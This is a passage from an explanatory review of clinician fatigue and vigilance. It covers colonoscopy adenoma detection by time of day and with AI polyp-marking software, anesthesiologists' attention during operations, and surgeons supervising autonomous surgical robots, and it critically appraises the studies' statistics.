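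Starting late could have a similar effect. *Delays in colonoscopy start time are associated with reductions in adenoma detection* (2020) covered 7,905 screening colonoscopies, of which 32% started more than an hour late. Endoscopists found adenomas in a smaller share of patients whose procedures started one to two hours late, even after the researchers adjusted for time of day, endoscopist and bowel preparation quality.

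### Half-day and full-day schedules

Comparing endoscopists who work all day with those who work only a morning or an afternoon helps to separate these causes. Afternoon patients have the same wait and laxative schedule whoever examines them. If patients or preparation caused the decline, an endoscopist who started work at 1 p.m. should also find fewer adenomas than a morning colleague, whereas if accumulated work caused it, only the full-day endoscopists should decline.

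*Study links physician fatigue to inaccurate colonoscopy reads*, from Becker's ASC, describes a comparison of full-day and half-day endoscopists. The full-day group's detection rate fell from 26% in the morning to 21% in the afternoon, while the half-day group's was about 27% in both. *Polyps are detected more often in early colonoscopies*, a study of one Chinese hospital's records from 2021, also reports poorer detection on continuous schedules.

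*Adenoma detection rate is not influenced by full day blocks* contradicts them. Among 3,085 patients, the afternoon rate was 35% for full-day endoscopists and 32% for those who worked only the afternoon (odds ratio 1.1, confidence interval 0.8 to 1.5). The lower end of that interval corresponds to a full-day rate about five points below the half-day rate, so the study does not rule out a modest loss. It does suggest that the six-point gap in the first study is at the high end of the effect a full day can have. None of these studies randomized endoscopists to schedules, and those who choose full days may differ from those who don't.

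Shorter sessions might still be a sensible precaution. Several hospitals saw no decline in polyp detection when they used three-hour shifts, 45-minute appointments or a limit of six patients in four hours, but most hospitals with long waiting lists would struggle to adopt these schedules.

According to NEJM Clinician, endoscopists who had performed emergency procedures overnight had a lower adenoma detection rate the next day than endoscopists in 8,734 comparison colonoscopies. Studies of post-call surgeons did not detect a similar effect in complication rates. But the post-overnight group included only 126 colonoscopies, and at a detection rate near 30%, chance alone could shift the rate in a group that size by eight percentage points either way.

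### Marking polyps on the screen

Computer-aided detection is software that analyzes the camera's video as the endoscopist works and marks anything that looks like a polyp. Developers train it on many images in which experts have outlined the polyps. The endoscopist decides whether the marked spot is a polyp and whether to remove it. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so it cannot help with a polyp behind a fold that the endoscopist didn't open. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomized trials, adenoma detection was 8.1 percentage points higher with the software.

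Software does not get tired, so it might help most when the endoscopist does. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, using data from two randomized trials with 1,780 patients in all at a hospital in Wuhan, China. The trials used two aids, one that marked polyps and one that monitored the camera's withdrawal and warned when it moved too fast or slipped past a stretch of bowel. The researchers split each half-day into an early and a late session, with the late ones running from 11 a.m. to 1 p.m. and from 3 to 5 p.m.

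Without aid, endoscopists found adenomas in 13.7% of patients in early sessions and 5.7% in late ones. With aid systems, the pooled rates were 23.0% and 22.1%. Lu and colleagues conclude that such systems could eliminate the decline.

The separate results are less clear-cut, and they also need comparing with a second study, *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* (Huang, Michal and colleagues, 2026). It covered 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal and compared each endoscopist's first three procedures of the day with the fourth to seventh.

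| Aid | Earlier in the session or day | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Wuhan, none | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| Wuhan, polyp marking only | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Wuhan, withdrawal monitoring only | 19.5% | 20.0% |
| Wuhan, both | 27.8% | 35.4% |
| Montreal, none | 39.4% | 40.9% |
| Montreal, polyp marking only | 49.9% | 39.9% |

*Adenoma detection rates in the studies by Lu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues.*

With polyp marking alone, detection fell by about ten percentage points in both cities. The fall in Wuhan was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but the group had only 268 patients, and the fall was at least as large as the one without any aid. The steady pooled figure therefore comes from the groups with withdrawal monitoring. Part of the late loss in Wuhan seems to have come from how endoscopists moved the camera. Speed can't be the whole explanation, since unaided detection also fell, from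 17.5% to 7.1%, in examinations where withdrawal took at least six minutes.

The Wuhan trials randomly assigned patients to an aid but not to a time of day. Late patients were slightly younger, and fewer had come for screening, so comparing aided with unaided patients within the late sessions is more reliable than comparing late patients with early ones. The aids multiplied the odds of finding an adenoma by 3.8 in late sessions and by 1.6 in early sessions. By a rough calculation, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But the late unaided rate is based on 15 patients with an adenoma, and a rate that low gives an aid unusual room to improve it.

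Lu and colleagues also saw unaided detection rise from 9.0% at 8 a.m. to 15.2% at 9 a.m. They suggest that endoscopists need to warm up, as the Lyon researchers suggested surgeons do. Endoscopists found an adenoma in only six of the 67 patients in the 8 a.m. hour, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

Huang and colleagues attribute their result to alert fatigue, meaning that endoscopists respond less to the software's prompts after hours of seeing them. They inferred this from the lower detection rate, and the evidence that the software's benefit declined is borderline. Its advantage shrank by about 11.5 percentage points between the earlier and later procedures, with an interval of roughly −1 to 24 by a simple calculation that ignores the study's adjustments.

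*Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a 2025 trial at several hospitals, suggests the opposite. Marking polyps with AI raised the detection rate by 11.0 percentage points before noon and 15.6 points after noon. Nearly all the extra adenomas were five millimeters or smaller. AI did not change the number of large adenomas found, which are the most likely to become cancer. It is still unclear whether polyp marking helps tired endoscopists more than fresh ones.

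### Working without the aid again

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how endoscopists who have grown used to AI software perform without it. At the end of 2021, four Polish centers introduced software that marks polyps and, for a trial, switched it on or off at random by date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

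Detection without the aid fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648. The odds ratio, adjusted for the patients' age and sex, was 0.69. Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspects that over-reliance on the software played a part, according to Fortune (2025). The paper suggests that endoscopists used to the aid become less motivated and less focused when they search without it.

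Dates were randomized only after the software was introduced, so the main comparison is before-and-after, and it could be affected by Poland's suspension of its bowel cancer screening program on 1 January 2022. The suspension let the centers take more patients off their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Patients who had been waiting may have had fewer adenomas, for reasons that age and sex do not capture. Centers without the software went through the same suspension, so their detection rates over those months would have shown whether the fall also happened without it.

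The detection rate with the aid gives a further reason for doubt. It was 25.3% in the second period, below the 28.4% that the same endoscopists had achieved without the aid, although chance could explain that gap. Lost skill at unaided search should not have lowered the aided rate, unless endoscopists had also stopped searching for themselves when the software was on. A change in the patients would have lowered both the aided and unaided rates.

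Detection also fell unevenly, from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. If the women's rate had not changed, the overall fall would have been about two points instead of six. The most likely explanation is that a few endoscopists had an unusually good first period and then returned to normal, for reasons unrelated to sex. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may have happened at the centers with the highest initial rates. They had no data on withdrawal times, which might have shown whether endoscopists were searching less carefully.

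Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, likewise warned against blaming the software alone in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura's group, describes the opposite result, in which endoscopists learned from the software over time. The Polish finding is weak evidence that three months with an aid erodes decades of skill, but it justifies the randomized crossover trial that its researchers call for.

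### Searching and watching

An endoscopist sets the pace, steers the camera, washes away residue and goes back for a second look, so a tired one can miss a polyp by never bringing it into view as well as by failing to recognize it. Someone watching while a machine or a colleague controls the view can make only the second kind of mistake, but cannot slow down when unsure. The Wuhan results suggest that handling the scope accounts for some of the loss in detection late in a session, and that part would not affect someone who only watches.

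The signals and timing also differ from those in Mackworth's experiments, where observers watched for rare signals for two hours. Endoscopists in these studies often found an adenoma in a quarter or more of their patients, and each examination lasts about half an hour, with a pause before the next patient. The vigilance decrement sets in within about the length of a single colonoscopy, so a decline that appears only at the ninth patient is a slower process. Its small size is weak evidence of how well a person would watch a quiet screen for three hours.

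Software that marks polyps shifts the endoscopist's job partly from searching to monitoring. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when the software was on, and another in which readers of mammograms detected fewer cancers when they expected computer support. Tracking endoscopists' eyes at the start and end of a full day of colonoscopies, with and without the software, would show whether they leave more of the search to it as they tire.

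## Anesthesiologists as monitors

Anesthesiologists spend much of an operation watching for changes that may never come, whereas endoscopists search for something that is often there. The motto of the American Society of Anesthesiologists is "Vigilance." The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's *Fatigue & the Practice of Anesthesiology* suggests that monitoring a patient may be particularly vulnerable to fatigue.

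### Busy and quiet periods

A general anesthetic has three phases. During induction, the clinician gives the drugs that make the patient unconscious and usually puts a breathing tube into the windpipe. During maintenance, the clinician keeps the patient asleep while the surgeon operates. At emergence, the clinician turns off the anesthetic and gives pure oxygen until the patient wakes. In 319 planned operations at a hospital in Nashville, Tennessee, induction took a median of 15 minutes and emergence 12. Maintenance typically took between one and a half and two and a half hours.

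Anesthesiologists work hardest at the start and end of an anesthetic and may have little to do in between. Weinger, Reddy and Slagle (2004), in *Multiple Measures of Anesthesia Workload During Teaching and Nonteaching Cases*, followed 24 anesthetics and found that clinicians' heart rates and workload ratings were higher during induction and emergence than during maintenance. Slagle and Weinger (2009), in *Effects of Intraoperative Reading on Vigilance and Workload during Anesthesia Care*, cite early studies in which clinicians had no visible task for up to 40% of a routine case, and a survey in which almost 90% of 57 anesthesia clinicians admitted to occasional "extreme" boredom.

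Deviations from the plan are common, though. In the Nashville operations, 193 of the 319 clinicians' cases (60%) included at least one departure from expected or optimal care for that patient. Anesthesiologists therefore have something to notice in most cases, unlike Mackworth's observers, and only the dangerous events are rare.

### How quickly clinicians notice a planted signal

To measure attention without waiting for real emergencies, Loeb (1993), in *A measure of intraoperative attention to monitor displays*, displayed false abnormal values on the patient monitor during 60 operations and timed how long eight residents took to notice them. The residents took 61 seconds on average and noticed 56% of the values within a minute. They missed 16%, about 70 of 439, for the whole five minutes each stayed on the screen. They were slower and missed more during induction than later in the case,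 and they were slower when the patient was sicker.

In a second experiment, with ten residents and 73 operations, an observer also logged every look at the monitors. During induction, the residents spent less time looking, and each look was shorter. Loeb concluded that busy residents glance at the monitor for a particular number instead of scanning the whole display. In all phases, they usually looked several times before they noticed the abnormal value.

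The kind of signal used to test vigilance also matters. In an APSF report on this work, residents pressed a button when they saw a signal, either on a display with no clinical meaning or on the systolic pressure display. Their speed on the meaningless display correlated with how much they watched the monitors, while their speed on the pressure display correlated with how busy they felt. The researchers therefore thought that a clinically relevant signal might be a better test of vigilance.

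Weinger's group used a simpler signal, a red light among the monitors that came on at random. The clinician said or signaled that it was on, and an observer recorded the delay. *The effect of electronic record keeping and transesophageal echocardiography* reports on 20 heart bypass operations, observed from induction until the start of the heart-lung machine. Clinicians took an average of 57 seconds to respond before the breathing tube was in and 31 seconds afterwards. Residents also responded more slowly while examining the heart with an ultrasound probe. Electronic record keeping made no difference to response times.

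Teaching can have a similar effect. According to AHRQ's *Teaching anesthesia during surgery may be a distraction*, anesthesiologists who were teaching took significantly longer to respond to the light during induction and emergence than those who were not.

In all of these experiments, clinicians detected signals more slowly when they were busy. Detection was not worst in the quiet middle of the case in any of them, although research on the vigilance decrement would predict a decline there. But the signals came every few minutes, and each one may have made the clinician a little more alert, as the telephone call did for Mackworth's observers. A clinician who had seen nothing unusual for two hours might respond differently.

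### Reading and browsing during quiet periods

If boredom lowers alertness, reading might help a clinician stay awake, but it might also draw attention away from the patient. Slagle and Weinger studied 172 daytime cases at two teaching hospitals in San Diego between 1998 and 2002. The clinicians, mostly residents, knew that an observer was recording their work but not that the researchers were interested in reading.

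Clinicians read in 60 of the 172 cases (35%), always during maintenance. The researchers compared the reading periods with the rest of maintenance in the same cases, and with 78 similar cases in which nobody read.

| | While reading | Same cases, not reading | Cases without reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent watching monitors | 14.6% | 15.3% | 15.4% |
| Time spent keeping the record | 5.1% | 15.7% | 16.2% |
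| Clinician's workload rating (6 to 20) | 7.9 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| Average response to the light | 27.9 seconds | 29.4 seconds | 26.5 seconds |

*Results from the study by Slagle and Weinger.*

Reading took time from record keeping, conversation and manual work, but clinicians watched the monitors about as much as before and responded to the light at about the same speed. The light came on every 7 to 15 minutes, so it probably came on about 160 times while somebody was reading. If so, a rough calculation suggests that reading slowed the average response by at most about eight seconds.

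Long delays matter more than the average because they are the most likely to harm a patient. Individual response times ranged from 1 second to 506 seconds (more than eight minutes), and the longest occurred when the clinician was not reading. The study was too small to show whether reading makes long delays more frequent. Clinicians also chose when to read, presumably when the patient was stable and they felt able to, so the results provide little evidence about what would happen if a tired clinician read at a worse moment.

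The same researchers observed the Nashville operations between 2007 and 2009, in operating rooms that each had a computer with internet access. At least one activity unrelated to patient care took place in 54% of cases, and personal browsing was the most common. These activities took up about 2% of the time in a typical case that included them. The researchers reported a median length of 2.3 seconds for these activities, which seems inconsistent with their figures for personal browsing. In half of the cases with browsing, the average spell lasted about 15 seconds or more.

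After adjustment, clinicians responded to the light 27% more slowly in cases without such distractions (confidence interval 7% to 49%). Browsing could have kept clinicians alert, but it is at least as likely that they browse in easier cases, where they also respond faster. The difference between distracted and undistracted periods within the same cases was not statistically significant.

The same data provide a rough check on whether attention fades in long cases. After adjustment, responses were about a quarter faster in long operations than in short ones. This may be partly because the busy start and end make up less of a long case, so the comparison does not directly test the vigilance decrement. Clinicians' responses had no detectable relation to how long they had slept the night before.

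Two anesthesiologists reviewed the cases that had both distractions and unplanned events. They found three events that coincided with a distraction and judged that the distraction caused none of them. In one, a resident was looking up the next patient on the computer while the current patient's heart rate fell to 38 beats a minute. The heart monitor's alarm was switched off. The resident noticed when a separate pulse alarm sounded, and treated the patient, whose blood pressure had dropped to 81/44. The reviewers thought the distraction had probably delayed detection.

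A 2012 search of 5,822 malpractice claims over events during surgery found only 13 in which distractions unrelated to care played a part. Clinicians seldom record that they were browsing the internet, so the true number could be higher. Some insurers ask anesthesiologists not to read in the operating room, and some training programs forbid it. Slagle and Weinger warn that such bans may backfire if reading helps clinicians stay awake.

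### Residents who had not slept

*Simulation study of rested versus sleep-deprived anesthesiologists* (Howard, Gaba and Smith, 2003) tested fatigue more directly. Twelve residents each gave a four-hour anesthetic to a simulated patient on two mornings. Before one session, they had been awake for at least 25 hours. Before the other, they had started work at 10 a.m. four days in a row, which let them sleep more than two hours longer than usual. After this extra sleep, they were better rested than most surgeons researchers have counted as rested.

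The residents took the psychomotor vigilance test during the night and three times during the simulation session. After the sleepless night, their median reaction times in the session averaged 365, 283 and 311 milliseconds, compared with about 236 each time when rested. The fastest tenth of their responses slowed by only about 20 to 35 milliseconds. The slowest tenth took very roughly 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, compared with a third of a second when rested, which means many of them were lapses. Sleep loss mainly made these residents briefly stop responding, and between lapses they were nearly as quick as usual.

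The sleepless residents were visibly sleepier on video and spent more time asleep during the case. One resident slept through two planted signals, 160 and 215 minutes into the case. The sleepless residents took longer to notice all three types of planted signal, although the difference was statistically significant for only one type.

The researchers also staged two clinical problems during each case, and the residents managed them about equally well in both conditions. This result is often the one emphasized, but an experiment this small could easily have missed a serious risk. Suppose a sleepless resident dozes for 12 minutes of a four-hour case, or 5% of the time. A problem that begins at a random moment then has a 5% chance of starting while the resident is asleep, so with 12 residents and two problems each, only about one of the 24 problems would start unwatched. The other 23 would rouse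 a drowsy resident and give the resident something to do, which is when tired people perform best.

Other simulator experiments found more harm. In an older one, 21 residents who watched simulated monitors for important changes while dealing with a distraction scored 57 after 24 hours on call and 66 when rested. In *Effect of sleep deprivation after a night shift duty* (Arzalier-Daret, Buléon and Bocca, 2018), trainees handled two simulated emergencies, one after a night shift and one when rested, in random order. Observers who did not know which was which rated their performance lower after the night shift. This experiment tested how trainees handled a crisis once it was obvious, so it suggests that fatigue may impair anesthesiologists' responses as well as their monitoring.

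Reaction tests taken at work show the same daily rhythm as those taken in the laboratory. In *Sleep loss and performance of anaesthesia trainees and specialists*, scores varied with the body clock in both trainees and specialists, even though their shifts and workloads differed. The researchers point out that nobody knows how a person's score relates to how safely they give an anesthetic.

### Sixteen hours or more at work

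A 2026 registry study looked for harm to patients in 1,648,720 operations, involving 1,711 attending anesthesiologists at 36 US institutions between 2010 and 2020. In 11,556 of the operations (0.7%), the anesthesiologist had already worked in operating rooms for at least 16 hours, with no recorded break, when the case began. The study compared these patients with the same anesthesiologist's other patients, adjusting for the patients' illnesses, the urgency and type of surgery, and the hour it started.

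The main outcome was death in hospital or a major complication. ReachMD's *Extended Anesthesiologist Work Periods and Postoperative Outcomes* (2026) reports adjusted rates of 12.1% in long work periods and 12.0% otherwise (difference 0.1 percentage points, confidence interval −0.4 to 0.5). Deaths alone differed more clearly, at 1.3% and 1.0% (difference 0.3 points, confidence interval 0.1 to 0.5, p = 0.009). That would be about 35 extra deaths in the 11,556 operations, or one in 330.

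When a study's primary result is null, a significant secondary result is easy to overrate or to dismiss. Researchers choose one primary outcome in advance to limit the risk of a false positive, and each secondary outcome they test adds to that risk. This study had at least eight secondary outcomes, including stroke, heart attack and kidney injury. If long hours affected none of them and the outcomes were independent, there would be about a 7% chance that at least one would reach a p-value of 0.009 or lower. A common correction, which divides the usual 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, would lower the threshold to about 0.006, and the result for deaths would narrowly miss it.

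The null result does not contradict the rise in deaths, though. The confidence interval for the main outcome extends to a rise of 0.5 points, which easily includes 0.3. By the same rough method used for the surgeons' registry, the study had 80% power only for a rise of about 0.6 points. A composite can also miss additional deaths, because a patient who has a major complication counts once whether they survive or die. If tired anesthesiologists did not cause more complications but rescued fewer patients who had them, deaths would rise and the composite would hardly change.

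The pattern across longer and shorter stretches is less convincing. With a threshold of 12 hours instead of 16, the composite rose by 1.1 points (confidence interval 0.8 to 1.5). With a threshold of 20 hours, there was no difference. Harm from fatigue should grow with hours awake, so a larger effect at 12 hours suggests that something else contributes. An anesthesiologist who starts at 7 a.m. reaches 12 hours in the early evening, when operations under way or about to begin may be more urgent than the records show. The 20-hour result could also be due to chance, because few anesthesiologists work that long.

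Other people in the room were probably tired too. At 11 p.m. the surgeon may also have worked since morning, and fewer colleagues are around to help. The study followed patients only until they left hospital. It measured hours from the times when anesthesiologists signed in to cases, so it could not show who had rested between them. A death rate three per 1,000 higher is also large compared with the number of deaths that doctors attribute to anesthesia, which was an objection to the Ontario handover study too. The finding is a reason to repeat the analysis with deaths as the primary outcome, but it is not yet good evidence that long shifts by anesthesiologists kill patients.

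### One anesthesiologist, several rooms

In many US hospitals, an attending anesthesiologist directs the anesthesia for several operations at once. A resident or a nurse anesthetist (a nurse with specialist training in anesthesia) stays with each patient while the attending moves between rooms, as the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist's workload* explains.

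*Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (2022) compared 578,815 patients who had major surgery at 23 hospitals. For each operation, the researchers averaged the number of rooms the attending anesthesiologist covered during the case. If the attending covered two rooms for two hours and four rooms for a third hour, the average would be about 2.7. They then matched patients so that the groups were similar in health, type of operation and hospital.

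| Rooms covered, on average | Patients | Death or major complication | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% | 1 (reference) |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% | 1.04 (1.01 to 1.08) |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% | 1.15 (1.09 to 1.21) |

*Outcomes within 30 days. A further 48,555 patients had an attending who covered only their operation.*

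The difference between the first and last rows is one more patient with a bad outcome in about 145. This result is more believable than the one for long hours because the risk rises in steps with the exposure. Hospitals probably choose simpler cases for an attending who covers four rooms, and any such differences that the matching missed would make covering four rooms look safer than it is. There could also be a bias in the other direction, because the whole hospital may be short of staff on days when one doctor covers four rooms, and fewer ward nurses could cause complications after surgery.

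The study concerns divided supervision more than fading vigilance, because someone else was watching each patient throughout. The likelier problem is that two patients need the attending at once, which can happen whether or not the attending is tired. If each room needs the attending for a random 20% of the time, then when a patient in one room needs help, the chance that another room already needs the attending is 20% with two rooms and 49% with four.

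### Redesigning the job

Anesthesiologists have tried to make patients' safety depend less on unaided watching. Weinger argued in *Lack of Outcome Data Makes Reading a Personal Decision* that the work and its equipment should be varied enough to prevent boredom but not so busy that they cause stress. In practice, the specialty has relied on alarms, audible monitors, a clinician who never leaves the room, and relief by another clinician.

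The pulse oximeter is a clear example of a monitor designed around the limits of attention. A clip on the finger shines light through the skin to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. The machine beeps with each heartbeat, and the pitch of the beep falls as the oxygen level does, so the clinician can hear the level drop while filling in the record or drawing up a drug. An alarm sounds if the level falls below a set limit. In Loeb's experiments, by contrast, the residents had to look at a number to notice that it had changed.

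The oximeter is also the only one of these measures to have been tested in a large randomized trial. In the early 1990s, Møller's group in Denmark randomly assigned 20,802 patients to monitoring with or without an oximeter. Clinicians who had one diagnosed low oxygen about 19 times as often, but complications after surgery and deaths were about as common in both groups. The trial was too small to show whether better detection saves lives, because anesthesia so rarely causes a death. If oximetry prevented one death in every 10,000 operations, the two groups would have differed by about one death.

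The evidence that alarms help is weaker. The resident in Nashville noticed the slow heartbeat because an alarm sounded, but another alarm that should have sounded first was switched off. Clinicians tend to silence alarms that often sound needlessly.

Since 1986, the American Society of Anesthesiologists' monitoring standards have required a qualified anesthesia clinician to stay in the room throughout every general anesthetic and continually check the patient's oxygen, breathing, circulation and temperature. No trial could ethically test this rule by leaving some patients without an anesthesia clinician. Hospitals adopted the rule at about the same time as oximeters and breath monitors, so researchers cannot tell how much of the later fall in deaths from anesthesia came from having a clinician present. The staffing study indirectly supports the rule, since patients did worse when the supervising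 doctor had less time for them, even though another clinician was always there.

The only evidence from patients on relief breaks comes from one of the handover cohorts, where results were slightly better with breaks, but easier cases could explain the difference. A benefit from breaks would fit Mackworth's finding that rest reduces the vigilance decrement.

Napping during a shift now has some experimental support. Respiratory Therapy describes a French trial, published in October 2026, that gave anesthesia and intensive care residents on 24-hour shifts a short scheduled nap. The researchers, led by Laura Schmidt, reported what they call initial evidence that a brief chance to nap could reduce the harm sleep loss does to residents' handling of simulated crises. A hospital that adopts naps still needs a second clinician to watch the patient while the first sleeps.

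## Surgeons watching a robot work on its own

Surgeons, unlike anesthesiologists, train to operate rather than to watch, but in a few procedures a robot now does some of the cutting while the surgeon watches. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review, places most commercial surgical robots at Level 0, or no autonomy, because the surgeon steers every movement. Exceptions used in hospitals include robots that cut prostate tissue with water and robots that mill bone.

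### Waterjets and bone mills

AquaBeam, which US regulators first authorized in 2017, treats an enlarged prostate that blocks the flow of urine by cutting it with a fast jet of salt water. According to *Updates in Urologic Robot Assisted Surgery*, the surgeon inspects the bladder through a rigid scope, inserts the jet's probe, anchors an arm and places an ultrasound probe in the rectum. The surgeon then maps the prostate on the ultrasound image and plans the cut. A motor then moves the nozzle while the surgeon monitors progress through the scope and on ultrasound, according to Innolitics' *K212835* (2021), a summary of one of the device's US clearances.

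In waterjet surgery for an enlarged prostate, the surgeon watches the automated cutting for a few minutes between two stretches of active work. In the WATER trial, which *Pharmacological and interventional treatment of benign prostatic obstruction* reviews, cutting took an average of 4 minutes with the waterjet and 27 minutes with standard surgery, in which the surgeon shaves the tissue away with an electrified wire loop. Symptoms had improved about equally in the two groups after two years. The waterjet needed extra time for setup and planning. In the Italian hospitals described in *Aquablation/AquaBeam Waterjet Therapy for Benign Prostatic Hyperplasia*, surgeons decided after the cutting whether to make a second pass, then removed the loose tissue with a loop and sealed the bleeding vessels.

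The surgeon mostly has to notice mismatches between the plan and the patient, such as a probe that has shifted or a jet that is cutting too close to the muscle that holds back urine. FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN170024)* lists a foot pedal among the system's main components. Many surgical cutting tools run only while someone holds a pedal down. A pedal that works this way gives some protection if the surgeon falls asleep, because the foot will probably relax, but it doesn't help if the surgeon is awake and pressing the pedal while thinking about the next patient.

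AquaBeam received another US clearance in June 2026, according to Innolitics' *K253211* (2026). Innolitics also reports that a newer waterjet system, HYDROS, has optional AI software that suggests the outline of the prostate and the points where cutting should start and end. With this software, lapses of attention also matter before the jet starts. If a tired surgeon accepts a badly placed outline, the robot will follow it exactly, so comparing its movements with the plan on the screen will not reveal the error.

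Other robots mill the bone for an artificial knee. *THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty* (Liow, Chin and colleagues, 2017) describes one such system as "active-autonomous." Before the operation, the surgeon plans the implant's position on a 3D image. The robotic arm then makes the bone cuts by itself, as *Bone Cuts Accuracy of a System for Total Knee Arthroplasty* confirms. During the cutting, the surgeon has to check that the leg has not moved and that ligaments and tendons stay clear of the cutter.

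Reports usually time the whole operation rather than the milling. In *Does Resident Rotation Affect the Learning Curve of Active Robotic TKA?*, 60 knee replacements with an active robot took an average of 126.5 minutes. *Early Learning Curve in Robotic-Assisted Total Knee Arthroplasty* times the cutting separately, but for a robotic device that the surgeon may have guided by hand. Cutting took 13% of the operating time, or about 13 minutes of a median of 98, and ranged from 7 to 32 minutes. If fully automatic milling takes about as long, the surgeon watches for between a few minutes and half an hour.

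Surgeons have had to take over from these robots fairly often. *Complications and downsides of the robotic total knee arthroplasty*, a systematic review, includes an early series of 62 planned operations with ROBODOC, the forerunner of TSolution One. Surgeons abandoned the robotic method in 22 of them, ten after milling had begun. They therefore took over in one in five of the roughly 50 operations that reached milling. The robot may have stopped by itself in some of these cases, so the figure does not show how well surgeons noticed problems. But surgeons who have to finish one knee in five by hand have good reason to pay attention, and they would have less reason with a more reliable robot.

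### The gallbladder experiments

Research systems attempt harder tasks on soft tissue. At Johns Hopkins University, Kim, Chen and colleagues (*SRT-H*, 2025) trained a da Vinci robot to clip and cut the gallbladder's duct and artery, which is one phase of gallbladder removal. The phase has 17 steps, such as grabbing the gallbladder and placing the second clip on the left tube.

Two AI models control the robot, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research. Every three seconds, a planning model receives the five latest camera images and outputs the next step in words. It also outputs a flag for whether the robot needs to correct itself, and a corrective instruction such as moving the right arm to the right. A second model uses either the next step or the correction, together with the camera images, to produce about two seconds of movement. The researchers trained both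 models on about 17 hours of recordings of people operating the robot on 34 pig gallbladders. For some recordings, they deliberately put the robot in a bad position, such as a missed grasp, and showed it how to recover.

The robot completed all 17 steps on each of eight gallbladders it had not encountered before, although it paused for people to load clips and change tools. It was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon in a preliminary comparison, but its movements were smoother. All the gallbladders came from dead animals, so the tissue did not bleed or move with breathing.

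Eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true success rate as low as 63% (the lower end of the 95% confidence interval). *SRT-H* (2025) notes on its project page that small failure rates add up over a long sequence. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, the robot would complete all 17 steps in only 84% of operations. It would still have about a one-in-four chance of succeeding in all eight tests, so the experiment cannot show whether the robot would need rescuing in one operation in six or almost never.

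As of October 2026, SRT-H does not appear to have been tested in a live animal or a patient. An earlier Johns Hopkins robot operated on the bowel of a live pig in 2022, according to HuffPost Greece, but it needed specially marked tissue. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, a robot controlled the camera by itself throughout complete operations on living tissue while a surgeon operated. Liang, Thareja and colleagues (2026) removed gallbladders from two live pigs with a humanoid robot, but surgeons controlled it remotely throughout (*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery*).

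### Why watching could be tiring

An operating surgeon has constant reasons to stay alert, because each movement needs a decision and the surgeon can see at once from the tissue whether it worked. While the robot works on its own, the surgeon may have nothing to do for minutes at a time. Signals that call for action are rare, and a surgeon who misses one may not find out until much later. Mackworth's watchers were in much the same position, and they did better when someone told them how they were performing.

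Better robots would make the signals rarer still. If each of the 17 steps succeeded 99.9% of the time, a surgeon supervising five such operations a week would have to step in about once in 59 operations, or every 12 weeks. At 99.99%, it would be about once in 590 operations, or roughly every two years. The surgeon would also get less practice at taking over.

A robot that corrects its own mistakes adds another difficulty, because the supervising surgeon has to judge whether it is about to do so. In one of the Johns Hopkins videos, the clip applier wrongly reaches for both tubes, and the planning model then redirects it to one. A surgeon who has seen a hundred such corrections will probably learn to wait, which is harmless after a missed grasp but could be disastrous before a cut. The planning model correctly identified the need for a correction 95% of the time, so it will sometimes fail to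 correct an error that the surgeon expects it to fix.

Sleep loss should make all this worse, because a post-call surgeon sitting still at a console loses much of the stimulation of operating. Supervising a robot also depends heavily on situation awareness, which observers rated lower in post-call surgeons.

### What driving research adds

Drivers of partly automated cars have a similar job. In one of the driving experiments on passive fatigue, responses began to worsen after 40 minutes. If surgeons tired at the same rate, a four-minute waterjet phase or half an hour of milling would end before their responses worsened. But fatigue in those experiments came mostly from the drive itself. The responses of a surgeon who starts an autonomous phase after a night on call, or in the sixth hour of an operation, may worsen much sooner.

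The closest thing to a takeover experiment at a surgical console also involves cars. *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* describes an experiment in which 15 licensed drivers used the surgeon's console of a da Vinci robot to take control of a simulated self-driving car in an emergency. Some of the car's alarms were false, and sometimes another car was approaching in the other lane. The researchers measured situation awareness partly by freezing the simulation and asking questions about the scene. They chose the console because it limits the user's view of the surroundings, as it does for surgeons. They were not testing fatigue, but their method would suit a study of tired surgeons.

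Driving differs from surgery in ways that affect how far the results apply. A car that needs a driver's help may be a second or two from a crash, and stopping in traffic can be dangerous. A surgical robot can often hold still while the surgeon looks around, though there is less time for this if a vessel is already bleeding. The surgeon's difficulty is more often understanding what the robot has done, such as which clip it put on which tube, because an error made several steps earlier may no longer be obvious. Surgeons also have colleagues in the room, while most drivers in the experiments had to notice hazards on their own.

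### Saving effort or losing activity

One of the Johns Hopkins researchers told Courthouse News that robots could make surgery "less mentally and physically taxing," so that "if you're the 6 p.m. patient, you still get a really good surgery." On this view, effort tires surgeons, so a surgeon will be fresher for the hard steps if a robot takes over the routine ones.

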